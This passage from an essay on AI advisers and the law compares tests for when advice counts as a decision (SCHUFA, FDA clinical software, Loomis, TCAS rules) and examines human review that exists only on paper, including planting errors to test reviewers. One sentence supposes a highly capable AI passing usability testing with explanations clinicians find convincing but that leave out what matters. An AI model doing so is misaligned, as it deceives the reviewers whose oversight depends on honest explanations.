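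Before the accident, international rules were not clear enough about which instruction took priority. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

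The instruction is still called an "advisory", but it is no longer advice. Hobbes thought that a promise to follow counsel turned it into a command, and the 2003 rule has much the same effect. Airbus has since built an autopilot mode that can fly the manoeuvre itself. The mode changes very little for a pilot who would have obeyed correctly anyway, as the equivalence claim predicts.

TCAS's authority is also narrow. It controls vertical movement for about a minute at most, and then the pilots return to the controller's instructions. Engineers had tested it in simulations and on airliners during the 1980s, and large US passenger aircraft had carried it since the early 1990s. Because everyone knew the system now had priority, identifiable engineers and regulators became responsible for its mistakes. They later improved how it reverses an advisory when one crew moves the wrong way, and the EU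 required the new version on airliners from December 2015.

### What the tests imply for a far more capable adviser

These rules use different tests for authority, so the same AI could be an adviser under one and a decision-maker under another.

| Test | Example | Result for an adviser far more capable than its user |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly people rely on it | SCHUFA | Nearly all its advice on individuals would count as a decision |
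| Whether the user can review it | US clinical software | Regulators would have to test whatever users can't judge |
| Whether it changes the outcome | *Loomis*, Article 6(3) of the AI Act | It could escape the rule only where it made little difference |
| Whether an authority has granted it priority | TCAS | It could openly decide, but only on tasks that people can test |

The reliance test is hard to evade by calling something advice. If an AI is much better than its users, sensible users will nearly always follow it, and the law will treat it as deciding. But the remedy may be weak. OQ could ask for a human to intervene, but a bank employee who doesn't understand the score can only confirm it or overrule it on a hunch. OQ's right to correct her data may help her more, because she knows her own debts better than the bank. Article 22 also protects only individuals whose data a system processes.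 An AI that advises a central bank on interest rates could affect millions of borrowers without making a decision about any of them in the article's sense.

The ability to review is the criterion closest to the first step of the argument about authority, because it depends on whether people can evaluate the advice. When they can't, the criterion works well if the regulator can test the adviser in trials, but there may be no such trial for a plan that people can carry out only once. The criterion also favors explanations that seem clear. The FDA mentions that developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. A very capable AI could do well in such testing with explanations that clinicians find convincing but that leave out what matters.

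The advice's effect on the outcome comes closest to what "control" means, but a rule against letting advice determine the result limits the adviser in exactly the cases where it could help. Suppose a judge and a far better adviser agree on 80 cases out of 100. The advice changes nothing in those 80. In the other 20, the judge gains from the advice only if it changes her mind. Wisconsin may still be right to accept this drawback. Raz's exception for matters that people should decide for themselves might cover a prison sentence, since a community may want punishment decided by people it can hold to account, even if a program could predict crime better.

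Aviation rules avoid the dilemma by openly giving the machine the decision. A resolution advisory would count as a decision under each of the other tests, since pilots must follow it, have no time to review it, and change course because of it. People accept this because the authority is public and limited, and because the system had to pass tests to get it. Giving an AI the same authority on questions of war would be much harder, because nobody can test it in thousands of realistic encounters and the task doesn't end after a minute.

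### Review that exists only on paper

People who are required to review a program's advice may sign off on it without really checking it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because they make a flawed program look acceptable and shift the blame to the person who signs. He proposed instead that agencies be required to show in advance that a program is suitable and that any human oversight of it works.

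Each of the tests about advice makes it easy to comply without properly evaluating the advice. Suppose a bank approves 10 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, and its lawyers worry that it relies too strongly on the score. It could tell staff to approve 40 more, chosen arbitrarily. The refusal rate would fall from 99% to 95%, though nobody would have evaluated any applications. A judge could paste the same paragraph of independent reasons into every sentence. A software company could attach a clear explanation that no doctor reads. An employer could meet much of its duty on automation bias with a training course, even though the doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in AI were still misled by its errors.

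In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, European regulators warned companies not to fabricate human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a computer's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. A review counts as oversight only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. But an outsider who sees only a signature can't tell whether the signer had any influence.

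A duty to review can still help people who can judge the advice but are afraid to reject it. If the law requires a hospital to give its nurses the authority to disregard the AI, a nurse who does so can cite that law when her manager asks why. The duty helps much less if the nurse can't tell whether the AI is wrong.

Regulators could also test the reviewers. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, a bank or hospital could plant wrong recommendations, prevent any that staff approved from causing harm, and publish the share that staff caught. This would soon reveal reviewers who approve everything. But as in the experiments on over-reliance, testers can plant only mistakes that they can recognise.
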